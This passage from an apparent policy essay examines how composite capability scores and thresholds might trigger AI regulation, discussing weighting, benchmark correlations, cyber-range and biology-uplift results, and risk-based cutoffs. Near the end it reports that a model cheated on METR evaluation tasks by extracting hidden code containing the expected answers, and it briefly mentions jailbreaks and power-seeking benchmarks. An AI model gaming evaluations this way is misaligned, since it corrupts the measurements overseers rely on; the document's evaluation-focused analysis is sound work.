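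A score of zero in one domain may not matter if a model can work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe models that compensate for having no lasting memory by handling very long texts, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they can create a brittle illusion of general ability. That criticism is fair if the aim is to compare a machine with a human mind, but someone worried about harm needs to know whether the workaround is good enough for the task. An AI clerk that rereads the case file every morning may not need to remember it overnight. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect rereading to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, as many long plans do.

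It makes sense to test models against a threshold with the tools that users would give them. Burden and colleagues likewise think the authority should specify the permitted tools in advance and make them the same for every model.

### Tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) includes breadth in a proposed set of legal tiers that would restrict what developers may do. A system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree. Strong autonomy means carrying out long or complex tasks without much human oversight. Strong generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the system was not specifically trained for, and being able to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general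 system, across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | Condition | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the three | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | one of the three | nothing | safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | two of the three | registration | official approval of evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| 3 | all three | official approval of a safety and security plan | certified mathematical proof that the system meets its safety specifications |
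| 4 | over 10^27 FLOP in training, or over 10^20 FLOP a second in use | prohibited until an international agreement | prohibited until an international agreement |

The institute, a campaigning organisation, puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, in Tier 1 because it is excellent at one task but neither general nor autonomous. It also puts GPT-3 in Tier 1, because that model was very general but not good at much. It puts OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2 because it was both general and intelligent.

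A flat generalist would therefore face some duties even if it did not match experts in any domain, as a composite threshold is supposed to ensure. If 0.9 counts as expert level, Model A is general but not intelligent, so it falls in Tier 1, or in Tier 2 if it can also work by itself. But the institute gives no test or score for any of the three properties, so developers and officials could easily disagree about whether a system is "strong".

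Like domain thresholds, the count also misses systems that fall just short of strong on all three properties. These systems land in Tier 0 and have no duties. Because the count doesn't record which properties are present, a narrow scientific tool and a mediocre chatbot face the same audit requirement, although auditors would need to look for very different dangers.

Leading models have advanced since the institute published the scheme in February 2025. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took many steps without human direction, so today's frontier systems arguably have all three properties. Tier 3 would require developers to prove mathematically that such a system is controllable, which would work much like a ban on release until such proofs become practical. The institute hopes that AI will soon make them practical by writing code that people can verify.

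### What weights mean

A weighted average also requires a choice of weights, even if they are all equal. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that giving every domain 10% is a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. He finds this implausible because a slow system can still learn, but one that stores no memories can't build on experience.

Reynolds suggests basing weights partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people and partly on which abilities seem to depend on others. His example gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 7% to storing memories and 6% to speed. His full set of weights, applied to the published results, raises GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%. The missing ability that troubled him, storing memories, now lowers the score by 7 points instead of 10. He calls the weights illustrative and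 recommends reporting the result next to the equal-weight score.

People easily misread weights. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and Joint Research Centre, 2008) explains that the weights in a sum are rates of exchange. If biology has a weight of 0.4 and persuasion 0.2, one extra point in biology is worth two in persuasion, but this doesn't mean that biology is essential. If no amount of skill elsewhere can replace an ability, the authority needs a non-compensatory rule, such as a minimum score for that domain, rather than a larger weight.

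Leaving a domain out gives it a weight of zero, which can matter more than any change to the weights of the other domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that is half sensorimotor ability and half the average of four cognitive domains. If Model A's four domains were those cognitive ones and it had no body, it would score 0.35. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills out, and under that approach Model A would still score 0.70.

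### Why statistics cannot supply the weights

Principal component analysis, the source of the weights in the proposed EU score, may not resolve these disputes, because it gives more weight to tests whose results are correlated. The *Handbook* cautions that such weights correct for overlap between indicators and do not measure how important each one is.

Weighting tests by their first principal component can leave a dangerous ability out of the general score. Suppose maths and coding scores have a correlation of 0.9, and scores on a virology test are unrelated to both. The first component would then give maths and coding equal weights and virology a weight of zero, because the virology test measures something the other tests don't. A developer could give a harmless model expert-level virology skills without changing its general score.

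A weight that reflected harm would have to equal the increase in expected harm when a model gains a point in one domain. For a plan with several stages, that increase depends on how good the model is at the other stages. An extra 0.1 in the fourth domain raises B's chance of completing the four-stage plan by 7.2 percentage points but A's by only 3.4, because B is better at the other three. The increase would also vary with the attacker, since the same 0.1 would help a group much less if it already had a specialist for that stage.

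Different harms also need different capability weights. Persuasion might deserve a large weight in an index of coup risk and a small one in an index of pandemic risk. An authority that wants a single number for both has to decide how many points of one risk are worth a point of the other, and it can't derive that from benchmark scores.

### Who should choose

Researchers can estimate how much an ability would help an attacker, and the *Handbook* describes ways of collecting weights from experts or the public. But deciding which harms a threshold should prevent, and how many useful products a country will delay to prevent them, is a political judgement. The case for leaving that judgement to a legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, is that the people who bear the risk can then object.

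Developers have too much at stake to choose the weights. B's developer would like the fourth domain to count for 40% of the total and the others for 20% each, which would reduce B's score to 0.58. A rival might propose 10% for the fourth domain and 30% for each of the others, which would raise it to 0.82. Both sets of weights could sound reasonable in a consultation, and Model A would score 0.70 either way.

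Burden and colleagues suggest that policymakers publish the cutoff and the reasons for it. Ravallion's criticism of the development index is a reason to also publish the trade-offs between domains, such as how many points in persuasion offset one point in biology. If policymakers can't justify a trade-off, they should set separate cutoffs for the two domains.

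## Does a general score track dangerous abilities?

If dangerous abilities rise with general ability, a regulator could set one cutoff on a general score and avoid deciding how many points in persuasion offset a point in biology. For this to work, models with higher general scores must also do better on tests of hazardous tasks, and better results on those tests must mean that real harm is more likely. Researchers have good evidence that hazardous knowledge rises with general ability. They have less evidence about whether the ability to carry out complete attacks does too, and very little about whether test scores predict harm.

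### Hazardous knowledge

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far common safety benchmarks depend on general ability. They worried that a company could train a larger model, score higher on such benchmarks, and present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including common-sense reasoning, mathematics and medical questions.
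2. They applied principal component analysis and used the first component, which held 70.8% of the variance, as each model's general score.
3. They ranked the models by general score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed.

For hazardous knowledge they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could be useful to an attacker. They counted wrong answers as safer, so their correlations are negative. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score means more hazardous knowledge, the results are:

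| Field | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high. Ren and colleagues compare such figures with the correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university-entrance exams. Even so, with a correlation of 0.875 among 26 models, a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about four places. Training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the models, tracked hazardous knowledge about as well as the general score did. In this sample, a regulator would have learned little more about hazardous knowledge from the benchmarks than from compute.

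The sample also made a high correlation easier to get because it covered such a wide range of models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Leading models are much closer together. If the scatter around the trend stayed the same, an ordinary correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.52 among models whose general scores were a third as spread out.

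Ren and colleagues found weaker relationships for some tests of behaviour. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 with the general score. More capable models therefore tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak, but the general score was a poor predictor of which models were easy to jailbreak.

### Studies of newer models

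Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the idea of a dominant general dimension but offers less evidence about hazards. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in leading models' scores on economic benchmarks. This figure measures how well those benchmarks agree, not whether a general score predicts a hazardous ability.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares capability with safety more directly, and finds that the most capable models often have lower safety scores. Its safety score is an average of four results. Two fall as a model gets better at answering WMDP's biology questions and predicting which proteins are toxic, and the other two rise as it refuses more harmful requests. A model can therefore get a low safety score because it knows more or because it refuses less. The capability score also includes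 a biology benchmark, so part of the pattern arises because models that do well on one kind of biology test also do well on another.

Benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave agree with each other much less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between them. The first component accounted for 48.7% of the variance, but when the analysis used rankings instead of raw scores, no component was larger than random data would produce. These benchmarks rank the models so differently that no general score could closely track all of them. It is uncertain whether the high correlations for hazardous knowledge hold among the leading models of 2026.

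### The cyber results of spring 2026

Testers can measure skill at cyber attacks more directly than skill at weapons work, because they can build a network and let a model attack it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

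Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete puzzles at that level before April 2025.

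AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table shows the results alongside the general scores from Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Epoch index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 156.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none listed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | none listed |
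| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 158.7 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts each, so the difference between them could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A developer can therefore make a model more dangerous without changing its name, and an index score for the earlier version would be out of date.

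AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 8 months according to a November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to a February 2026 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not measure by how much, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI also does not know whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend.

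### Was general ability on trend?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch index. If so, a regulator watching only the index would have seen little sign of the jump in cyber ability. But Marcus relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, noted that Epoch had not released an official score, and a commenter on Todd's post said Naam had converted scores from Anthropic's own version of the index.

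Anthropic's figures do show a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth on the company's version of the index sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it starts at Opus 4.6. The post also questions Naam's conversion, because his graph gives an older Claude model a score that doesn't match the public one. But Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, and the company may train its models with those in mind. Still, Mythos Preview may have been ahead of trend in general ability as well as in cyber offence, which makes it a weak example of an index missing a jump.

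GPT-5.5 is a better example because Epoch did score it. The model came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and scored 2.2 points higher, close to the 1.9 points expected at Epoch's long-run rate of 14 points a year. Its gain on the general index was therefore ordinary, but AISI found that it was well ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Opus 4.6 also got further into The Last Ones than GPT-5.4 did, although its index score was 1.5 points lower. That gap is well within the margin of error, but it shows that such a small difference in index scores is a poor guide to a particular skill.

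### How an index can miss a jump

An index dilutes a gain in one domain. Suppose a model takes ten tests of equal difficulty, each with a slope of 0.1 in Epoch's formula. It scores 50% on nine and 90% on the tenth, which covers cyber attacks. The cyber result alone would put the model 22 points above the difficulty of the tests. Its average across all ten is 54%, which puts it only 1.6 points above, or about six weeks of progress at the usual rate. An index with no cyber tests would not reflect the gain.

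Long attacks can also turn a small general improvement into a large change in what a model can finish. If the 32 steps of an attack are independent and equally hard, their chances multiply as in the six-stage plan:

| Success at each step | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| 93.0% | 10% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

A model whose reliability at each step of an attack rises by about two percentage points, from 96.3% to 98.4%, completes twice as many attacks. Tests of individual steps would show only the two-point gain. General and dangerous abilities rise together in this case, but a regulator who extrapolated a steady trend from the index would underestimate the number of completed attacks.

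Finally, the index is too imprecise to detect some sizeable changes. At the rates estimated in early 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled in the time the index took to rise about 5.5 points. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 is about 5 points wide, from 156.4 to 161.5. A general advance that normally accompanies most of a doubling in cyber task length could therefore go undetected.

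### From test scores to harm

A model that completes a simulated attack may fail against a real target. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to the network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that other leading models could get into a real company's systems, but one incident does not show how the chance of harm changes with a test score.

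A model can carry out every step of a cyberattack itself, but in biology someone usually has to do the laboratory work, and a model's good test results may not help that person much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. One group of 77 had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

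The tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. The main measure was how many people completed the core steps of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is a reason not to infer harm directly from test scores. The researchers chose these models partly for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and leading models were already outperforming experts on some of those benchmarks. Yet novices with access to a model with expert-level scores did not perform like experts. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups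 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped despite this result. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five laboratory tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small to answer its main question. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

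The trial also can't show what later models would do. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models available when the trial began, scores 147.1 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, which participants could use from 7 August, scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the stages separately, so the trial did not measure whether anyone could complete a whole project.

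The trial compared access to AI with no access, so it could not test whether models with higher scores help more. Testing that would require a separate group for each model. If 6.6% of novices finished with one model and 13.2% with a better one, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A study of five models would need about 1,600 people, more than ten times as many as this trial had.

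### A capability score plus safety benchmarks

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Joaquin Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A less capable model may help with a cyber attack that a more capable one would refuse. Risk also depends on which tools a model can use and how many people use it. Vanschoren helped design the proposed EU capability score, and his study belongs to the same collection of outside advice.

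He proposes a dual trigger, which would classify models as posing systemic risk by combining a capability score with the results of safety benchmarks. These benchmarks test directly for harmful answers and behaviour. To limit the cost, he suggests two tiers of testing:

1. Every general-purpose model takes inexpensive tests of general ability, along with quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model with low ability and no warning signs usually needs no further tests.
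2. More capable models take detailed tests for particular dangers, such as CBRN weapons and cyber offence. So do weaker models intended for high-risk fields, such as medical diagnosis.

The first tier has a gap that, by Vanschoren's own argument, it shouldn't have. A model with strong biological skills but a low general score could pass the quick tests, because they don't cover weapons. Nobody would then have to give it the second tier's biology tests unless its developer intended it for a high-risk field. Adding a short set of biology and cyber questions to the first tier would catch some of these models with little extra work.

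Vanschoren also leaves open whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. If it had to meet both, a highly capable model that reliably refused harmful requests would escape the heavier duties, even though anyone who stole its weights could remove the refusals. If one were enough, the rule could cover many weak models, since he notes that many models fail more than 10% of the prompts in one safety benchmark. Requiring only one trigger would fit current EU practice better, because the Commission already refuses to count safeguards when a provider contests the compute presumption.

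The second trigger is useful only if it adds information. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with general ability or compute, so a regulator who chose from those would largely measure the same thing twice. Jailbreak tests would add more information. WMDP would give the same result as the general score for most models, but it could still be worth including because it might catch the rare specialized model that the general score misses.

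### Harms that need breadth

None of these studies tests a composite score against a harm that requires competence in many fields, such as a seizure of power. The Last Ones has many steps, but they all belong to cyber offence, and the laboratory trial covers only biology. Ren and colleagues included a benchmark that measures how much power AI agents seek in text adventure games, and more capable models tended to seek more power, with a correlation of 0.46. But a model's tendency to seek power in a game does not show that it could replace a government's staff.

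Economic benchmarks are closer to the work of officials, but *One Capability or Many?* found that two ways of checking their validity disagree. Structural tests check whether scores on different benchmarks move together, and predictive tests check whether the scores predict something else. A composite score could therefore summarise economic benchmarks well without predicting whether a model could run an office.

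Researchers can't experiment on coups, but they could test whether AI can replace people. They could build teams of AI agents from models with different composite scores and have each team run a simulated public office for a month, handling cases, buying supplies and settling complaints. They would then count the human staff each office still needed. A composite threshold would be worth adding only if the composite score predicted that number better than training compute or the best score in a single domain. The models should come from about the same date, so that general progress doesn't inflate the result.

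## Where could a cutoff be set, and would it last?

No composite score has an obvious level at which a duty should begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold divides models into groups. A model one point below the cutoff is hardly safer than a model one point above it, so a regulator has to argue for whichever number it picks. It can base that argument on an existing model, human performance, a model's rank among its rivals, or an estimate of the harm a model could cause.

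### An existing model

A reference model is concrete and easy to explain. If testers run it and a new model on the same questions with the same tools, some errors affect both results and cancel out. The proposed EU score used GPT-4o as its reference, and OpenAI's monitoring rule uses Sol.

The best reason to choose a particular reference model is its safety record. If millions of people have used a model for a year without a catastrophe, a model of the same ability is probably tolerable too. The cutoff then marks the highest level of ability that people have experience with, and nobody knows what will happen above it. This is a more modest claim than saying that danger begins at the cutoff, and a regulator should make clear which it means.

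Reference models also become harder to use over time. Companies update and eventually withdraw them, but each new test has to be run on the old model too. A regulator would have to keep a working copy or rely on scores from tests that may soon be obsolete.

### A human baseline

A human baseline does not change as models improve, and it is the natural standard if the fear is that AI could replace officials and soldiers. But it is hard to decide which people to test and what counts as matching them.

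ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the test's maker tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that humans can solve every game. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median among the people who finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. "Human level" on this test could therefore mean 48% or 100%.

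METR's time horizon is expressed in hours of human work, which makes it attractive as a cutoff. A regulator could choose 40 hours, a working week. However, Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR drew its human times from a very small and biased sample. He also points out that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways METR acknowledges: a computer can mark every answer, no other agents are involved, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work.

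METR has since tried to narrow the gap with a November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore be far above a human baseline in coding and below it in judgement, which an official needs at least as much.

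### A rank among current models

A regulator can cover whichever models are the most advanced, without deciding what is dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition covers a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

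How many models a "within a year of the leader" definition covers depends on the pace of progress. At Epoch's long-run rate of 14 index points a year, it covers models within 14 points of the leader. If progress slowed to 4 points a year, it would cover only models within 4 points. As *Frontier AI Auditing* warns, a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope, even though the systems that dropped out would be as capable as before.

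The leading model may also be secret. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had seen. If the ranking includes them, an outside company can't work out its own position. If it excludes them, the regulator is measuring distance from a model that is no longer the best.

### An estimate of risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would derive the cutoff from the risk of harm. A regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

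Other industries offer little help with the first step. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to copy limits from elsewhere, and that the accepted annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Few regulators have systematically weighed costs against benefits, but the researchers think this may be necessary for AI, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

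A simple version of that calculation covers a model when:

probability of harm × loss × share averted > cost of the duty

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack using the model would cause a loss of €50 billion. The duty would avert 20% of the expected loss and cost €20 million a year. The break-even probability is:

€20 million ÷ (€50 billion × 0.2) = 0.002, or 0.2% a year

The regulator should cover any model whose yearly probability of enabling such an attack is higher than that. The result changes in proportion to each input.

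| Assumptions | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.2% |
| The duty averts 5% of the loss | 0.8% |
| The duty costs €200 million | 2% |
| The attack causes a loss of €5 billion | 2% |
| The duty is an examination that costs €1 million and averts 5% of the loss | 0.04% |

The last row gives a numerical reason for setting examination triggers lower than restriction triggers. The cost should include delays to useful products as well as the developer's own expenses. A regulator might also give extra weight to large disasters. The Dutch nuclear limit does this by requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

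### The missing link from score to probability

The formula gives a cutoff as a probability of harm, but testers measure scores. A regulator can't convert one into the other because nobody knows how the probability of harm rises with the score.

If the probability doubles with every 5 points on the Epoch index, a probability of 0.1% for a model that scores 150 rises to 0.2% at 155, while a probability of 0.01% at 150 reaches 0.2% only at about 172. An analyst could hardly rule out either starting figure, yet the two cutoffs are about 14 months of progress apart at the usual pace. Uncertainty about the doubling rate would widen the gap.

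Experience can't settle the matter soon. To show with 95% confidence that a model's yearly probability of catastrophe is below 0.2%, a regulator would need about 1,500 catastrophe-free years of use, added up across similar models. Thirty models used for a year without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly probabilities above roughly 10%. A clean record can therefore reassure a regulator about frequent harms, but it is very weak evidence against rare ones.

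*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to make the link explicit. These are diagrams of connected events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. Analysts could link a model's hacking skill to an attacker's chance of success, link that chance to the resulting damage, and revise the figures after real incidents. This would show which guesses are weakest, but analysts would still have to make them.

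Developers' thresholds mostly leave probability out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that even thresholds tied to harm scenarios mainly capture whether a harm is possible. Koessler and colleagues note that ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if attackers can't access the model. They also worry that companies will produce conveniently low estimates, and suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack.

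The formula is still useful because a regulator who uses it must publish assumptions that others can dispute, and because it can rule out some cutoffs. For example, nobody who believed the yearly probability was one in 10,000 could justify a €200 million duty with these figures.

### Fixed and moving cutoffs

A cutoff can stay at one level or move with the most advanced models, and a single word can determine which. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 2023 British government definition of frontier AI referred to "today's most advanced models", while the version adopted in Seoul in 2024 dropped "today's", so the standard rises as models improve.

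The difference in workload is large. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used releases from 2017 to 2023 to forecast how many models would pass various compute thresholds. The table shows their median forecasts for the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and for a moving cutoff that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The third column is the difference between successive totals.

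| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 15 |

The 90% range for the 2028 total is 103 to 306, and the range for the moving cutoff that year is 7 to 35. The database includes only notable models, so the medians for fixed thresholds are probably too low. The forecasts are about compute, but a fixed score would have the same problem as long as models kept improving.

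At €20 million each, duties on 165 models would cost €3.3 billion a year. The hundredth model probably adds less risk than the first, because an attacker already has 99 others to choose from. But exempting it could undo the benefit of covering the rest, since the attacker would switch to the exempt model. The regulator therefore has to apply the break-even calculation to the whole group, including any equivalent models it can't regulate.

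A moving cutoff keeps the workload steady by exempting older models as better ones appear. These models remain just as capable, and their developers could then remove the safeguards or publish the weights.

Fixed cutoffs suit harms against which society's defences improve slowly, such as biological attacks. They also suit the replacement of officials by AI, because the ability needed to run a ministry doesn't rise when a better model comes out. Moving cutoffs suit harms that come from being ahead of everyone else, such as a small group's exclusive access to superior weapons or strategy. They also suit dangers nobody has identified yet, which will probably appear first in the leading models.

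Cyber offence falls in between. Defenders can use new models to find and fix the flaws that an older model exploits, so the older model may become less dangerous, though more slowly for hospitals and small firms that seldom update their software. One compromise would be to use a moving cutoff to decide which models the rules cover, and to stop covering a model only after a separate decision that its particular dangers have passed.

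### How quickly tests expire

A fixed cutoff is useful only while the test behind it remains hard for new models. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43 in between. If a cutoff had been set at 50% at launch, the best model would have passed it in little more than a year.

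Tests can also become unreliable before models reach the maximum score. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A developer's model could have stayed below a cutoff on that test because its correct solutions were marked wrong.

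Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within a few months. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Their successor, Astra, scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions. Even the six-monthly review in the EU proposal would have been too slow to keep up with this change.

New tests give scores some room to rise again. GDPx, introduced in November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), covers 11 fields of work, and the best model completed only 12% of the tasks. But its makers chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, and they deliberately left out government. A high score would therefore provide little direct evidence about whether AI could replace officials.

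### One model, several scores

Astra scored 62.7% in one of its results on ARC-AGI-3, but its score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company, and in it a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features designed by the model's developer that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

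| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Scores on the test are near the maximum at every setting when the developer's features are used, but the test still separates good performance from bad without them. A cutoff of 80% would cover Astra only when it is tested with those features.

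OpenAI had already found the same effect in Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move and, in long games, its oldest moves as well. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and compressed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted a higher score when it argued that the harness had lowered Sol's result. If a high score brought heavy legal duties, a developer would have reason to defend the harness that produced the lower one.

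ARC Prize uses a standard harness to compare models and a second harness to find out what each model can do as its developer intended. Results from the second harness are usually the better guide to harm, because attackers will also use the stronger set-up.

Published comparisons often combine scores obtained under different conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. The two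 models also ran at different effort settings.

Safety filters can also change a ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GDPx overall, but Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads when the three fields affected by filters are excluded. A refusal counts as a failure, so a model with strong filters can look less capable than it is, and tests for a capability threshold should run with the filters off.

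A model's score on an index can also change because the publisher changes the tests. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, which replaced one coding test with a harder version and added a test of automating office workflows. The same model reportedly scored 61 on version 4.1.1. On those figures, a cutoff of 55 would have covered Astra before the revisions but not after them.

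### How METR counted cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on one marking decision. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the length of task that Sol could complete half the time in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
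|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The usual method puts Sol below a 40-hour cutoff, and the other two put it above. None of the three methods is clearly right for a safety threshold. Stealing an answer doesn't show that a model can do the task, but it does show some skill at breaking rules and getting into protected files. METR considered none of the figures robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

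The intervals were wide even without this complication. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Testers need tasks that a model fails in order to find the upper limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest in the suite.

### A disputed crossing at Anthropic

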